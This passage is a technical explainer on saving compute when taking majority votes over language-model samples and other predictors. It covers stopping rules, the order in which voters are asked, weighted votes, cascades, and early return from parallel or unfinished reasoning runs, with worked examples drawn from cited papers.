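Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of answers needed. Huang and colleagues show that no stopping rule based on counting answers can avoid this inverse-square growth. Knowing the shares reduces the number needed by a factor of about four, but that number still grows with the inverse square of the gap.

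On a multiple-choice question, a language model finishes its reasoning by assigning a probability to each option, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. One solution by a small Llama model, for instance, ended with probabilities of 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10. An ordinary vote keeps only the option picked, but a user can do better by recording all four probabilities. ASC-D, the full version of the betting rule, uses them by multiplying the balance after each sample by 1 + λ(θ_A − θ_B), where θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities of the two answers.

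How much the probabilities help depends on how they vary between samples. If every solution ends with probability 1 on one option, they add nothing to the vote. If every solution ends with the same probabilities, the number of samples needed grows only with the inverse of the gap. For shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it then falls from about 140 · ln(1/δ) to 10.5 · ln(1/δ). It cannot fall further, because a small fraction of future samples might put probability 1 on the runner-up, however consistent the samples so far have been.

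Recording only the probability of the chosen option, as confidence-weighted voting does, helps less than recording the probabilities of all the options. In an intermediate case where recording all the probabilities halved the compute needed, recording only the chosen option's probability reduced it by 1%.

Huang and colleagues tested ASC-D on 90 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of general-knowledge questions, using stored solutions by Qwen3-1.7B. They flattened the model's probabilities by different amounts to produce smaller gaps. At a typical gap of 0.61, ASC-D needed 25 samples for 95% confidence and PPR-1v1 needed 46. At a gap of 0.10, ASC-D needed 77 and PPR-1v1 needed 1,733. The two rules were about equally accurate (72% and 71% at the 0.10 gap) because both estimate the same mode.

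Flattening makes the probabilities more informative than usual, since a model that has finished reasoning is often nearly certain of its answer. Without flattening, and with a cap of 128 samples, ASC-D certified the mode in 90.8% of runs and PPR-1v1 in 88.7%. The advantage was larger for Llama-3.2-1B, at 56.6% compared with 36.1%. The method also needs a fixed list of options and access to the model's probabilities, so it does not yet apply to open-ended answers.

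## Which predictor to ask first

The stopping rules so far treat predictors as interchangeable. In practice, one language model may cost ten times as much as another, and one juror may nearly always vote to convict. A user who polls such predictors in turn has to choose which to ask next as well as when to stop.

In the simplest case, the poll still uses plain majority rule and curtailment, so the order of the voters affects how much compute it uses but never its result. Suppose the votes are independent, and the user knows how much compute each voter needs and how likely each is to vote for A rather than B.

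### The best order for a majority vote

Salloum and Breuer, and independently Ben-Dov, solved this problem in the early 1980s. Ben-Dov's *Optimal Testing Procedures for Special Structures of Coherent Systems* (1981) is about the cheapest way to find out, by testing single components, whether a machine works when it needs at least k of its n components to work. A majority vote among 11 predictors has the same form, with k = 6.

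If the user already knew that A would win and only had to prove it, asking voters in increasing order of c/p would use the least compute on average, where c is the compute a voter uses and p is the probability that it votes for A. This ratio is the average compute needed to get one vote for A. To prove that B wins, the user would rank voters by c/(1 − p) instead.

With N voters, N odd, proving that either A or B has won takes at least (N + 1)/2 votes. The user will therefore ask everyone in the first (N + 1)/2 places of the winner's ranking, whether the winner is A or B. Those places total N + 1 across the two rankings, but there are only N voters, so at least one voter is in the leading group of both. Asking that voter first is necessary whichever side wins. The user then repeats the calculation with the remaining voters and the number of votes each side still needs.

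Take three voters who each cost 1:

| Probability of voting A | Cost per vote for A | Cost per vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.25 |

Two votes for the same option decide the result. The user asks the 0.5 voter first because it belongs to both leading groups, with the 0.9 voter in A's and the 0.2 voter in B's. If the first vote is for A, the user asks the 0.9 voter next, and the poll ends there with probability 0.9. If it is for B, the user asks the 0.2 voter next, and the poll ends there with probability 0.8. The poll therefore takes an average of 2 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.15 votes.

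Starting with the 0.9 voter takes at least 2.47 votes on average, because that voter usually chooses A and the better of the other two then has only a 50% chance of ending the poll. Starting with the 0.2 voter takes 2.42. It is better to start with the least predictable voter, whose vote determines which of the predictable voters to ask next. Asking a predictable voter first reveals little and leaves one fewer predictable voter to finish the poll.

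The voter closest to 50% is not always the best one to ask first. When all voters cost the same, the two groups overlap at the voter in the middle of the ranking. If the probabilities of voting for A are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the best voter to start with is the 0.8 voter, because A is likely to win and the 0.5 voter is of little use in proving it. Starting with the 0.8 voter takes 2.18 votes on average, compared with 2.45 when starting with the 0.5 voter.

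The strategy also assumes that the votes are independent even when the right answer is unknown. Predictors that track the same truth are independent only given the right answer, because otherwise one "yes" makes another more likely. For example, if three predictors are right with probability 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, starting with the two most accurate takes the fewest votes on average. They disagree 34% of the time, so the poll takes an average of 2.34 votes, compared with 2.46 when it starts with the two least accurate.

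Liu and colleagues order their language models in this way. They rarely know a model's accuracy, so they look up similar earlier questions and measure how often the model agreed with the final vote. The score is

S = (ρ + m·z) / (2ρ + m),

where m is the amount of evidence found, z is the rate of agreement, and ρ controls how strongly the score is pulled towards one half when there is little evidence. With ρ = 1, a model that agreed with the vote on seven of eight similar questions scores 0.8, and a model without a history scores 0.5. A model that shares the majority's mistakes also scores well. This does no harm under curtailment, because the order cannot change the result and a misleading score costs only extra calls.

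### Several candidates and unequal prices

Hellerstein, Liu and Schewior extend the problem to any number of candidates in *Quickly Determining Who Won an Election* (2024). They do not expect an equally simple optimal strategy and instead look for strategies whose expected cost is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

The order in which to ask voters should depend on their likely votes as well as the compute they use. Suppose that 11 voters choose between A and B by majority. Five use almost no compute and will almost certainly vote A, five use just under 1 unit each and will almost certainly vote B, and one uses 1 unit and will almost certainly vote A. Asking them in increasing order of compute will almost certainly require all 11 votes, or about 6 units in total. Asking the first five and then the last one will almost certainly give A a majority for about 1 unit.

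Price is a good guide as long as three or more candidates can still win. When a win requires more than half of all votes, each vote counts against every candidate but one. Of any two candidates, at least one therefore moves closer to elimination with every vote. Hellerstein and colleagues use this in a two-phase algorithm:

1. Ask voters in increasing order of cost until at most two candidates can still win. This costs at most twice as much as an optimal strategy for the whole problem.
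2. Treat all opponents of one remaining candidate as a single opponent, and use the strategy for two candidates to find out whether that candidate has a majority. If not, do the same for the other. Each check costs at most as much as an optimal strategy, which also has to settle the same question.

The total is at most four times the optimum, or eight times if the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority. Under that rule, a single vote can change the gap between two candidates by two. This raises the bound for the first phase to four times the optimum, and the second phase adds up to four times more.

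These factors matter only when the predictors differ widely in how much compute they use. With 11 voters that use the same amount, curtailment needs between six and 11 votes, so the worst order uses at most 1.83 times as much compute as the best.

The two-candidate strategy may choose a new voter after every answer. To limit this, Hellerstein and colleagues replace each check in the second phase with a preset order. They build the order by merging two rankings of voters, one by cost per vote for the candidate and one by cost per vote against, with the total cost split about equally between them. This takes three rounds of adaptivity and gives an approximation factor of six. Merging the four rankings for both remaining candidates reduces the rounds to two but raises the factor to ten.

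A round in their sense is a preset order of voters with a stopping condition. The user asks one voter at a time and checks after each answer whether the round is over, so a single round can take as many steps as there are voters. An algorithm with two rounds may therefore still have a long latency.

### What a preset order costs

Some users need to fix the whole order in advance. A preset order takes little memory, and the next predictor can start before the current one has finished. The adaptivity gap measures how much worse a preset order can be than an adaptive strategy. For a given voting rule, it is the largest ratio, over all costs and probabilities, between the expected cost of the best preset order and that of the best adaptive strategy. Both may stop as soon as the result is certain. In the example with three voters, the best preset order takes 2.5 votes on average and the best adaptive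 strategy takes 2.15, a ratio of 1.16.

A preset order can lose more to an adaptive one in larger groups. *Non-Adaptive Evaluation of k-of-n Functions* (Nielsen, Rohwedder and Schewior, 2025) introduces its result with an example in which one voter's choice is a coin toss and the others split evenly between near-certain "yes" and near-certain "no". With 11 voters, the adaptive user needs six votes, from the undecided voter and then the five who will agree. A preset order has to put one camp before the other, so it takes six votes if the first camp agrees with the undecided voter and 11 if it doesn't, or 8.5 on average. As the number of voters grows, the ratio between the two methods approaches 1.5, which is the exact worst-case gap when every vote takes the same resources.

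Nielsen and colleagues prove that the gap is exactly 2 when costs differ. Their construction adds a large number of zero-cost votes, each a coin toss. If these do not settle the result, the user can still tell from them which side will win and how many more votes it needs. With five other voters in each camp, the adaptive user then needs 3 of their votes on average, while the best preset order needs 5.5. The ratio approaches 2 as the camps grow.

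The gap depends on the voting rule. If a single "yes" is enough to decide, there is no gap, because polling continues only while every answer is "no" and an adaptive user learns nothing that could change the order. For symmetric rules in general, where the result depends only on the number of "yes" votes, the gap is somewhere between 1.5 and 2 with equal costs.

Preset orders do much worse on rules with more structure. Hellerstein, Kletenik and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptivity Gaps for the Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation Problem*, study rules such as "yes if any one of several committees is unanimous". An adaptive user leaves a committee after its first "no", while a user with a preset order keeps querying members whose votes no longer matter. For rules of this kind, the gap between the two grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of voters, even if every vote takes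 the same amount of compute.

Finding the best preset order can also be hard. For majority votes where each vote takes the same compute, Nielsen and colleagues give an algorithm that gets as close to the optimum as the user wants, though a closer result takes more computation. Duman Keles, Hellerstein and colleagues (2025), in *An Exact Algorithm for the Unanimous Vote Problem*, give an exact algorithm for the simpler task of checking whether a vote is unanimous, where polling ends at the first disagreement. They start with a greedy order, which places at each position the voter most likely to end the poll there. For instance, if the votes so far would probably all be "yes", the next voter is the one most likely to say "no". They prove that the best order differs from the greedy one in its choice of voter at only one position, so the algorithm only has to try the alternatives there. Skipping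 this correction adds at most one vote on average.

The adaptivity gap for this task is about 1.2. Suppose one voter always says "no" and many others toss a coin. The adaptive user asks a coin-tosser first. After a "yes", the user asks the voter who always says "no", and the poll ends at two votes. After a "no", the user keeps asking coin-tossers until one says "yes", which takes two more votes on average. The average is 2.5 votes, compared with 3 for the best preset order.

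### Weighing votes by accuracy

Majority rule gives a predictor with an accuracy of 0.9 the same vote as one with 0.6. If the user knows the accuracies, a weighted vote is more accurate. As in the margin rule, each vote multiplies the odds of its answer by p/(1 − p), where p is now that predictor's own accuracy. If errors are independent, the logarithms of these factors add up. The weight of a vote is therefore its log-odds,

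w = ln(p/(1 − p)),

and the best decision is the answer with the larger total weight, provided both answers were equally likely beforehand. Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, point out that a predictor's weight doesn't depend on who else is in the group. Adding or removing predictors leaves all the other weights unchanged.

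The main example has two experts with accuracy 0.9 and three other voters with accuracy 0.6. One expert alone is right 90.0% of the time, a simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, and the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. Each expert has a weight of 2.20 and each other voter 0.41, so the experts decide the vote when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides it when they don't.

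Small changes in accuracy can change the best voting rule. With accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best voter outweighs the other two combined, and the group should follow that voter. If the weakest voter improves to 0.65, any two outweigh the third, and simple majority becomes the best rule.

A sequential vote can add up the same weights and stop when the total for one answer exceeds the total for the other by a set amount. If the difference is S, the leading answer is right with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a target of 95% requires a difference of 2.94. Two "yes" votes from predictors with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7 are enough, since their weights add up to 2.20 + 0.85 = 3.05. When all the predictors are equally accurate, this method is the same as the margin rule.

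Weighting the votes also lets curtailment stop the polling sooner. In Shapley and Grofman's group, the two experts together outweigh the other three members, so the user can ask the experts first and stop if they agree, which happens 82% of the time. Polling this way takes 2.45 votes on average, while a simple majority of five takes at least three.

The user usually has to estimate the accuracies. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) estimate them from each predictor's record of k right answers out of m. Putting k/m into the formula works well for long records, but it gives a predictor that got three out of three an infinite weight, which overrides all the others. For short records they analyse the much more cautious weight k/m − 1/2, which cannot make full use of a single outstanding predictor. A Bayesian estimate avoids infinite weights. If every accuracy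 was equally likely beforehand, three out of three counts as an accuracy of 4/5, which gives a weight of 1.39.

The rule tolerates moderate errors in the weights because the result depends only on which combinations of voters can win. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) gives an example with five experts whose accuracies are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. With the correct weights, the best expert outweighs the other four combined, and the group is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for a simple majority. The paper then sets the weights by how often each expert would agree with a judge who is right only 60% of the time. These weights underrate the best expert, whom the other four can now outvote, but the group is still right 89.8% of the time.

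### Information per unit of cost

To compare predictors that differ in both price and accuracy, the user needs to know how much an average vote contributes. A vote adds w to the right answer's lead with probability p and subtracts w with probability 1 − p, so it adds

(2p − 1) · ln(p/(1 − p))

on average. For equal predictors, this is the error exponent of the margin rule. Dividing it by the price gives the information per unit of cost, and the predictor with the highest value reaches a demanding target most cheaply.

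| Accuracy | Weight of a vote | Information per vote | Price that matches a 0.7 predictor costing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.76 | 5.2 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 7.8 |

One vote from a predictor with an accuracy of 0.9 is therefore worth about five votes from a predictor with an accuracy of 0.7. The formulas for the margin rule give a similar ratio. At 0.9, a lead of two votes gives 98.8% accuracy and takes 2.4 votes on average, while at 0.7, a lead of five gives 98.6% and takes 12.1.

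Berend and Kontorovich sum half this quantity over all the predictors in a group, and use the sum, Φ, to bound the error of a weighted vote taken all at once. The error is at most e^(−Φ/2). For the 11 predictors of the running example, the bound is 39% and the actual error is 7.8%. The sum is useful for comparing groups but doesn't give a good estimate of any one group's accuracy.

Mixing predictors has little benefit when fresh, independent votes are always available. *Randomized Sensor Selection in Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2009) accounts for each sensor's processing time and shows that, for a given true answer, the fastest policy uses only one sensor. But the best sensor may differ between the two possible answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 99% of questions whose right answer is "yes" and to half of those whose right answer is "no". A "no" from this model multiplies the odds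 of "no" by 50, while a "yes" only about doubles the odds of "yes". On average, a vote raises the natural log odds of the right answer by 1.61 if that answer is "no" but by only 0.64 if it is "yes". A user who leans towards "no" should therefore ask this model, and one who leans towards "yes" should ask a model with the opposite bias.

*Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to language models that differ in accuracy, price and speed. Its policy can switch models as answers come in, and according to its subtitle, two models are "(almost) all you need". Independent votes are harder to obtain than this theory assumes. A trained classifier gives the same answer each time for the same input, and a language model tends to repeat its mistakes, so a second predictor can be worth asking even if it looks worse when judged alone.

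### Learning the order from data

The predictors in a trained ensemble provide overlapping information. The two most accurate trees, for example, may be nearly identical, in which case the second adds almost nothing. Earlier work on random forests avoided this problem by polling the trees in random order, but a good order can reduce computation further.

Fan, Chu and colleagues (2002), in *Pruning and Dynamic Scheduling of Cost-Sensitive Ensembles*, first removed more than 90% of the models in their ensembles without losing accuracy. They then ran the remaining models in a fixed order, ranked by how useful each was on its own, and stopped once they could predict the full ensemble's answer from the partial result with enough confidence. This reduced the expected number of models run by another 25% to 75%.

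In *Quit When You Can*, Wang, Gupta and You (2018) choose the order and the stopping thresholds together. Their ensembles add up scores instead of votes. After each model, the classifier stops if the running total is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. To fill the next place in the order, the algorithm tries every remaining model on a set of sample inputs, which don't need correct answers. It sets each model's thresholds as tightly as the permitted disagreement rate allows, then picks the model that uses the least compute per input settled.

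In a small example from the paper, three models can settle two, three and four of eight inputs respectively, and the last two models overlap on one input. Running the models in order from most inputs settled to fewest takes an average of 1.75 models per input, compared with 2.13 in the reverse order.

On two public datasets and two commercial filtering tasks, the method made classification two to four times faster and was about 1.5 times as fast as earlier methods. An ensemble of 500 trees that ran about 40 of them on average was more accurate than an ensemble trained with 40 trees. On a dataset of incomes, the method of Fan and colleagues did worse than training a smaller ensemble, probably because ranking models one by one doesn't account for their overlap.

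Random order performed best in one of the six experiments, which used 500 independently trained models that behaved very much alike. Wang and colleagues suspect that the optimised order overfitted the sample. Their limit on disagreement is an average over the sample inputs, so it gives no guarantee for any single input.

### Cascades

A cascade first runs a model that needs little compute, and runs one that needs more only if the first model's confidence is low. Viola and Jones used the idea in 2001 for real-time face detection, with simple classifiers that rejected most of an image before more complex ones processed the rest. FrugalGPT, by Chen and colleagues, applies it to language models from different providers. A router instead picks one model for each question before any model has answered.

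Suppose one model uses 1 unit of compute per question and is right 70% of the time. Its confidence is high on half of the questions, where it is right 90% of the time, and low on the other half, where it is right 50% of the time. A second model uses 10 units per question and is right on 98% of the first half and 82% of the second, or 90% overall.

| Strategy | Average cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
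| Cheap model only | 1 | 0.70 |
| Cascade | 6 | 0.86 |
| Costly model only | 10 | 0.90 |

The cascade runs the low-compute model on every question and the high-compute model on half of them. It loses four points of accuracy, all on questions where the low-compute model gave a wrong answer with high confidence. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of L units, the cascade has the lowest total of compute and losses for L between about 31 and 100. The low-compute model alone is better below that range, and the high-compute model alone is better above it.

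The cascade's accuracy depends on whether the first model's confidence predicts its correctness. If the two were unrelated, the cascade would use the same 6 units of compute but be right only 80% of the time. In this example, the first model's low-confidence answers are right half the time, so they have a log-odds weight of zero, and a simple cascade loses nothing by discarding them after escalation. If they were right 65% of the time, they would carry some evidence, which a rule that adds up weights could use.

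Escalated questions have to wait for both models. If the fast model takes 1 unit of time and the slow one 5, the cascade takes 3.5 on average but 6 on every question it escalates. Polling a single model sequentially has a similar drawback. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) tested two small Qwen3.5 models on 32 multiple-choice questions each, comparing 16 parallel calls with several stopping rules that made calls one at a time or in groups of four. The 16 parallel calls finished sooner than all of the stopping rules, even though those rules could skip calls.

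In the same experiment, one rule first had to learn typical answer patterns from eight answers to each of 32 separate calibration questions. For the smaller model, calibration and the 32 test questions together took more tokens than always making 16 calls on the test questions. A cascade that needs sample questions to set its confidence threshold also uses extra compute at the start, which it recovers only if enough questions follow.

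## Running predictors at once and returning early

A parallel vote can have a stopping rule too. The user starts all 11 predictors together, counts the answers as they arrive, and decides without waiting for all of them. Deciding early saves time, and cancelling the predictors that are still running also saves compute.

### Returning once six answers agree

Suppose that each predictor's run time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and that it has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. An exponential run time has no memory. However long a predictor has been running, it needs one more unit of time on average. While m predictors are running, the next answer therefore arrives after 1/m on average. The first of 11 answers takes 1/11, the second another 1/10, and so on until the last predictor runs alone for a full unit. Waiting for all 11 takes

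1/11 + 1/10 + … + 1/2 + 1 = 3.02

units of time on average, and half of that goes on the last two predictors.

The result is certain once six answers agree, so the user can count answers as they arrive and curtail the poll at that point. The sixth answer arrives after 0.74 on average, the eighth after 1.19 and the eleventh after 3.02. Weighting each arrival time by the probability that the poll ends with that answer gives an average latency of 1.45, less than half the 3.02 it takes to receive all eleven.

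The same method gives the compute. Between one answer and the next, m predictors run for 1/m each on average, so each answer the user waits for takes one unit of compute in total. This includes the partial work of runs that the user later cancels. With curtailment, the user waits for 8.33 answers on average, so the compute falls from 11 units to 8.33. If the user returns early but lets the other predictors finish, the compute is still 11 units.

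| Method | Latency | Compute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all 11 | 3.02 | 11 | 0.922 |
| Return once six agree and cancel the rest | 1.45 | 8.33 | 0.922 |
| Ask one at a time until six agree | 8.33 | 8.33 | 0.922 |
| Ask one at a time until one answer leads by three | 6.41 | 6.41 | 0.927 |
| Keep 11 running until one answer leads by three | 0.58 | 6.41 | 0.927 |

Early return uses 30% more compute than asking predictors one at a time until an answer leads by three, but it is more than four times as fast. The last row combines the two methods. It assumes that the supply of predictors is unlimited and that the user starts a new one whenever another finishes. Answers then arrive at 11 per unit of time, so the 6.41 votes that the margin rule needs take 0.58 units.

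These figures depend heavily on the exponential distribution, under which some predictors finish almost at once. If every predictor takes exactly one unit of time, no answer arrives before time 1, and by then the user has paid for all 11. Early return saves nothing in that case. A uniform distribution between 0.5 and 1.5 lies between the two extremes:

| Run times (mean 1) | Latency, all 11 answers | Latency, six matching answers | Compute with cancellation |
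|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 11.0 |
| Uniform from 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.42 | 1.19 | 10.5 |
| Exponential | 3.02 | 1.45 | 8.3 |

A parallel vote takes longer when the predictors' run times vary. Returning early removes only part of this delay, so the vote still takes longer with exponentially distributed run times than with equal ones.

### When quick answers are more or less accurate

The calculations so far assume that speed is unrelated to correctness. Suppose instead that wrong answers take twice as long as right ones on average, still with exponential run times. The first of the 11 answers to arrive is then right 82% of the time, compared with 70% for a predictor picked at random. If wrong answers take half as long on average, the first answer is right only 56% of the time.

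The rule that waits for six matching answers has an accuracy of 92.2% in both cases, because the missing answers cannot change the result. A link between speed and correctness therefore affects only how long this rule takes. Rules that stop before the result is certain give more weight to the quick predictors, so the link can also affect what they return.

*Accuracy and Decision Time for Sequential Decision Aggregation* (Dandach, Carli and Bullo, 2010) analyses a family of early-return rules. In its model, N identical deciders each gather independent, noisy observations and choose between two hypotheses once they have enough evidence. A central counter returns the group's decision as soon as q deciders agree. If both sides reach q in the same time step with equal numbers, the counter waits until one side is ahead. Setting q = 1 gives the fastest rule, and setting q just over N/2 gives the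 majority rule.

Under the fastest rule, as the group grows, its decision time approaches the earliest moment at which any individual could decide. In a large group many individuals decide at that moment, and the group's decision is the majority decision among them. The group's accuracy therefore tends to 100% if individuals who decide at that moment are more often right than wrong, and to zero if they are more often wrong, regardless of how accurate individuals are over all their decisions.

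An individual can be accurate overall and still be wrong whenever it decides quickly. Suppose each observation is right 70% of the time, and a decider answers "no" once "no" leads by two observations but answers "yes" only once "yes" leads by four. Alone, it is right on 82% of the questions whose answer is "yes" and on 97% of the others. But it can decide after as few as two observations, and a decision that early is always "no". In a group of 11 that adopts the first decision any member reaches, at least one member decides this early on 65% of the "yes" questions, which makes the group wrong. In a group of 100, this happens on almost all of them.

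The majority rule does not have this weakness. Dandach and colleagues show that its accuracy follows the same binomial formula as a full vote, regardless of timing. As the group grows, its decision time levels off at the time when an individual has a 50% chance of having decided correctly. With the exponential run times of the running example, that time is ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25. Adding predictors therefore adds almost no latency under early return, whereas the time needed to collect every answer keeps growing and reaches 5.2 units for 101 predictors.

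Dandach and colleagues compared the speed of the fastest rule and the majority rule at equal accuracy by adjusting how much evidence each decider required until the two groups made errors equally often. At an error rate of 5%, the majority rule became quicker once groups reached five deciders, and at 10% once they reached nine. At very low error rates, the majority rule was always quicker. Under the fastest rule, a single decider's mistake can become the group's answer, so each decider needs strong evidence, which takes time to gather. The majority rule lets each decide sooner, on weaker evidence, because the others can outvote its mistakes.

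### Answering with the first runs to finish

For trained models, the link between speed and correctness has to be measured, and it can be strong. *Speed is Confidence* (2026) ran 12 small models in parallel, each repeating its computation until a halting signal passed a threshold. Using the answer from the first model to halt took 18.5 steps and was right 97.2% of the time. Averaging the probabilities of all 12 took 192 steps and was right 91.5% of the time.

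Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, looked for the same link in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They generated 20 answers per question with each model. The questions came from three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT) and from the science questions of GPQA. For every question, they compared the answer with the shortest chain, the one with the longest chain and one picked at random. Average accuracy on the three competitions was as follows for the four main models:

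| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

In their method, short-m@k, the user starts k runs in parallel, cancels the rest as soon as m have finished thinking, and takes a majority vote among those m. If the vote is tied, the user takes the answer from the shortest chain. If runs that finish sooner were not more likely to be correct, stopping early would only make the ensemble smaller and the vote less accurate.

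With reasoning models, voting among the first three answers to finish did better than the full vote for nearly every model and number of runs. With R1-32B and five runs, it took 33% less time than the full vote and was more accurate. Taking only the first answer saved more; LN-Super-49B reached 57% accuracy on the competitions this way, with about 40% fewer thinking tokens than a majority vote needed for the same accuracy. But if the first answer is wrong, there are no others to outvote it, and as the number of runs grew, the full vote became more accurate than the first answer for three of the four models.

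The savings from short-m@k come mostly from ignoring answers that could still have changed the vote. Waiting until the result is certain would save much less, because chain lengths don't vary enough. Among 20 runs on a question, the shortest chain was on average 52% to 69% as long as a random one, and the longest was 130% to 171% as long. This range is close to that of a uniform distribution from 0.5 to 1.5 times the mean, under which waiting for six matching answers out of 11 saves only a sixth of the time.

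In four of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the shortest chain did worse than a random one. The largest gap was for QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, where the shortest chain scored 66.7% and a random one scored 72.3%. R1-32B lost 1.6 points on HMMT, and R1-670B lost about half a point on both AIME 2024 and GPQA. On a set of 30 problems, each question is worth 3.3 points, so these losses could easily be due to chance, as could some of the smaller gains.

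The comparison excludes runs that were still thinking after 32,768 tokens, which Hassid and colleagues say are often stuck in a loop. Including them would have lowered the scores of the random and longest chains, so short chains probably have a larger advantage than the table shows. The exclusion also makes run times look more even than they are. A user who waits for every run has to wait for the looping ones to reach the limit.

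A short chain suggests a right answer only when compared with other chains on the same question, because the models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest third of the questions as on the easiest. Within each third, right answers usually had shorter chains than wrong ones, except in the hardest third of GPQA, where their chains were as long or slightly longer for all four models. On such questions, the first answers to arrive are no more likely to be right than later ones.

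The method also works without parallel machines. A user who runs one chain after another can cancel any chain that grows longer than the m-th shortest one so far. Running the chains in sequence saves less than the parallel version, but in the same experiments it did better than a full vote that used the same number of tokens.

### Reading votes from unfinished runs

A reasoning model often settles on an answer long before it stops writing. The user can probe an unfinished run for its current answer by copying the run, adding a marker that ends the thinking, and letting the model answer from what it has written so far. The original run continues unchanged. Regular probes let the user follow the vote before any run has finished.

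In *Parallel-Probe*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) probed runs of four Qwen3 models every 500 tokens as they worked on competition mathematics. On average, the answer that eventually won the vote first took the lead at 31% of the longest run's length. A few very long runs accounted for much of the remaining wait.

Parallel-Probe, their stopping rule, ends the vote when the leading answer has stayed the same for a set number of probes in a row. It also cancels any run that keeps disagreeing with the leader. Neither rule applies during a warm-up period, because early answers are unreliable. Zheng and colleagues simulated votes among 64 runs by drawing from 128 stored runs per problem. They used the number of tokens that have to follow one another as a measure of latency. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the averages were:

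| Method | Accuracy | Total tokens | Tokens in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vote of 64 | 68.6% | 1,101,000 | 31,900 |
| Beta rule, one run at a time | 68.6% | 399,000 | 399,000 |
| Parallel-Probe | 68.5% | 825,000 | 21,600 |

The Beta rule, which works only with finished answers, used less than half as many tokens as Parallel-Probe but would have kept the user waiting 18 times as long. Across the four models, Parallel-Probe cut sequential tokens by 31–36% and total tokens by 22–26%. Accuracy changed by half a point or less, except with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where it fell by 1.9 points.

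An answer that has led the vote for a while can still lose. *MARS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition problem on which 89% of runs first gave the same wrong answer. That answer led until about halfway through, when enough runs had changed their answers for the right one to overtake it. A rule that stops once the leader is stable would stop too soon on such a problem.

MARS instead asks whether the runs still in progress could overturn the vote. At each probe, it estimates for every unfinished run the probability s that its final answer will differ from its current one. It then assumes that the switches go as badly as possible for the leader:

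- A run that leaves the leader for a rival reduces the lead over that rival by 2.
- A run that moves from some third answer to the rival reduces it by 1.
- A run that leaves the rival increases it by at least 1.

Call these losses c, so that c is 2, 1 or −1. With N runs in total, n of them unfinished, the rule stops when

lead ≥ Σ s · c + √(2n · ln(N/δ))

holds for every rival, where the sum covers the unfinished runs. One of the rivals is an imaginary answer with no votes yet, in case a new answer turns up late. The square root allows for bad luck, that is, for more harmful switches than expected.

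Suppose that 300 of 512 runs favour the leader and 150 favour a rival. Of the runs still in progress, 100 favour the leader, 60 the rival and 40 other answers. If each has a 20% chance of switching, the expected loss is 0.2 × (200 − 60 + 40) = 36 votes. With δ = 5%, the allowance for bad luck adds another 61. The total of 97 is less than the lead of 150, so the lead is safe. If each run had a 60% chance of switching, the total would be 169, and the vote would continue.

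Under this rule, the early answer differs from the full vote with probability at most δ. This guarantee holds only if the switching probabilities are the true ones and the runs switch independently of one another given everything seen so far. Like the disagreement rates of tree ensembles, it covers agreement with the full vote, not correctness. The rule is also of little use for small ensembles. With 11 predictors, five of them unfinished, the allowance alone is 7.3 votes, so the rule may keep waiting even when all six finished answers agree and already form a majority.

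The version that Chen and colleagues tested has no such guarantee. It drops the allowance for bad luck and softens the worst-case assumption by an amount that it learns for each question. It also has to estimate the switching probabilities, so it lets 16 warm-up runs on the same question finish and fits a simple statistical model to them. The model predicts a switch from the length of the run so far, the confidence of its current answer, the trend in that confidence, how often the answer has changed, and how long it has stayed the same. The warm-up runs can reveal when early answers to a question rarely last.

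The test simulated votes among 512 runs with three models on three sets of 30 competition problems. MARS used 25–47% fewer tokens than the full vote, and accuracy changed by −0.6 to +0.8 points. Knowing exactly which runs would switch would have increased the savings by only one to four percentage points. These savings exclude the tokens spent on probes, which add at most 50 for every 2,048 tokens of a run.

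The time saved is less clear, because Chen and colleagues counted tokens, not seconds. In their written procedure, the main runs start only after the 16 warm-up runs finish, which adds a round of waiting. A user could start all the runs together, but MARS still could not stop the vote until the slowest warm-up run finished. With exponential run times, that would take 3.4 units of time on average, half as long as waiting for the slowest of 512 runs.

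Parallel-Probe did much worse in the same experiments than in its original evaluation. Chen and colleagues probed less often, every 2,048 tokens, and required three unchanged probes in a row instead of the original 14, which covers about as many tokens. With this setting, Parallel-Probe saved 20–51% of the tokens but lost between 6 and 45 percentage points of accuracy. On HMMT problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 34.6%. When 14 unchanged probes were required, Parallel-Probe kept its accuracy but saved at most 4% of the tokens, since most runs ended before their fourteenth probe.

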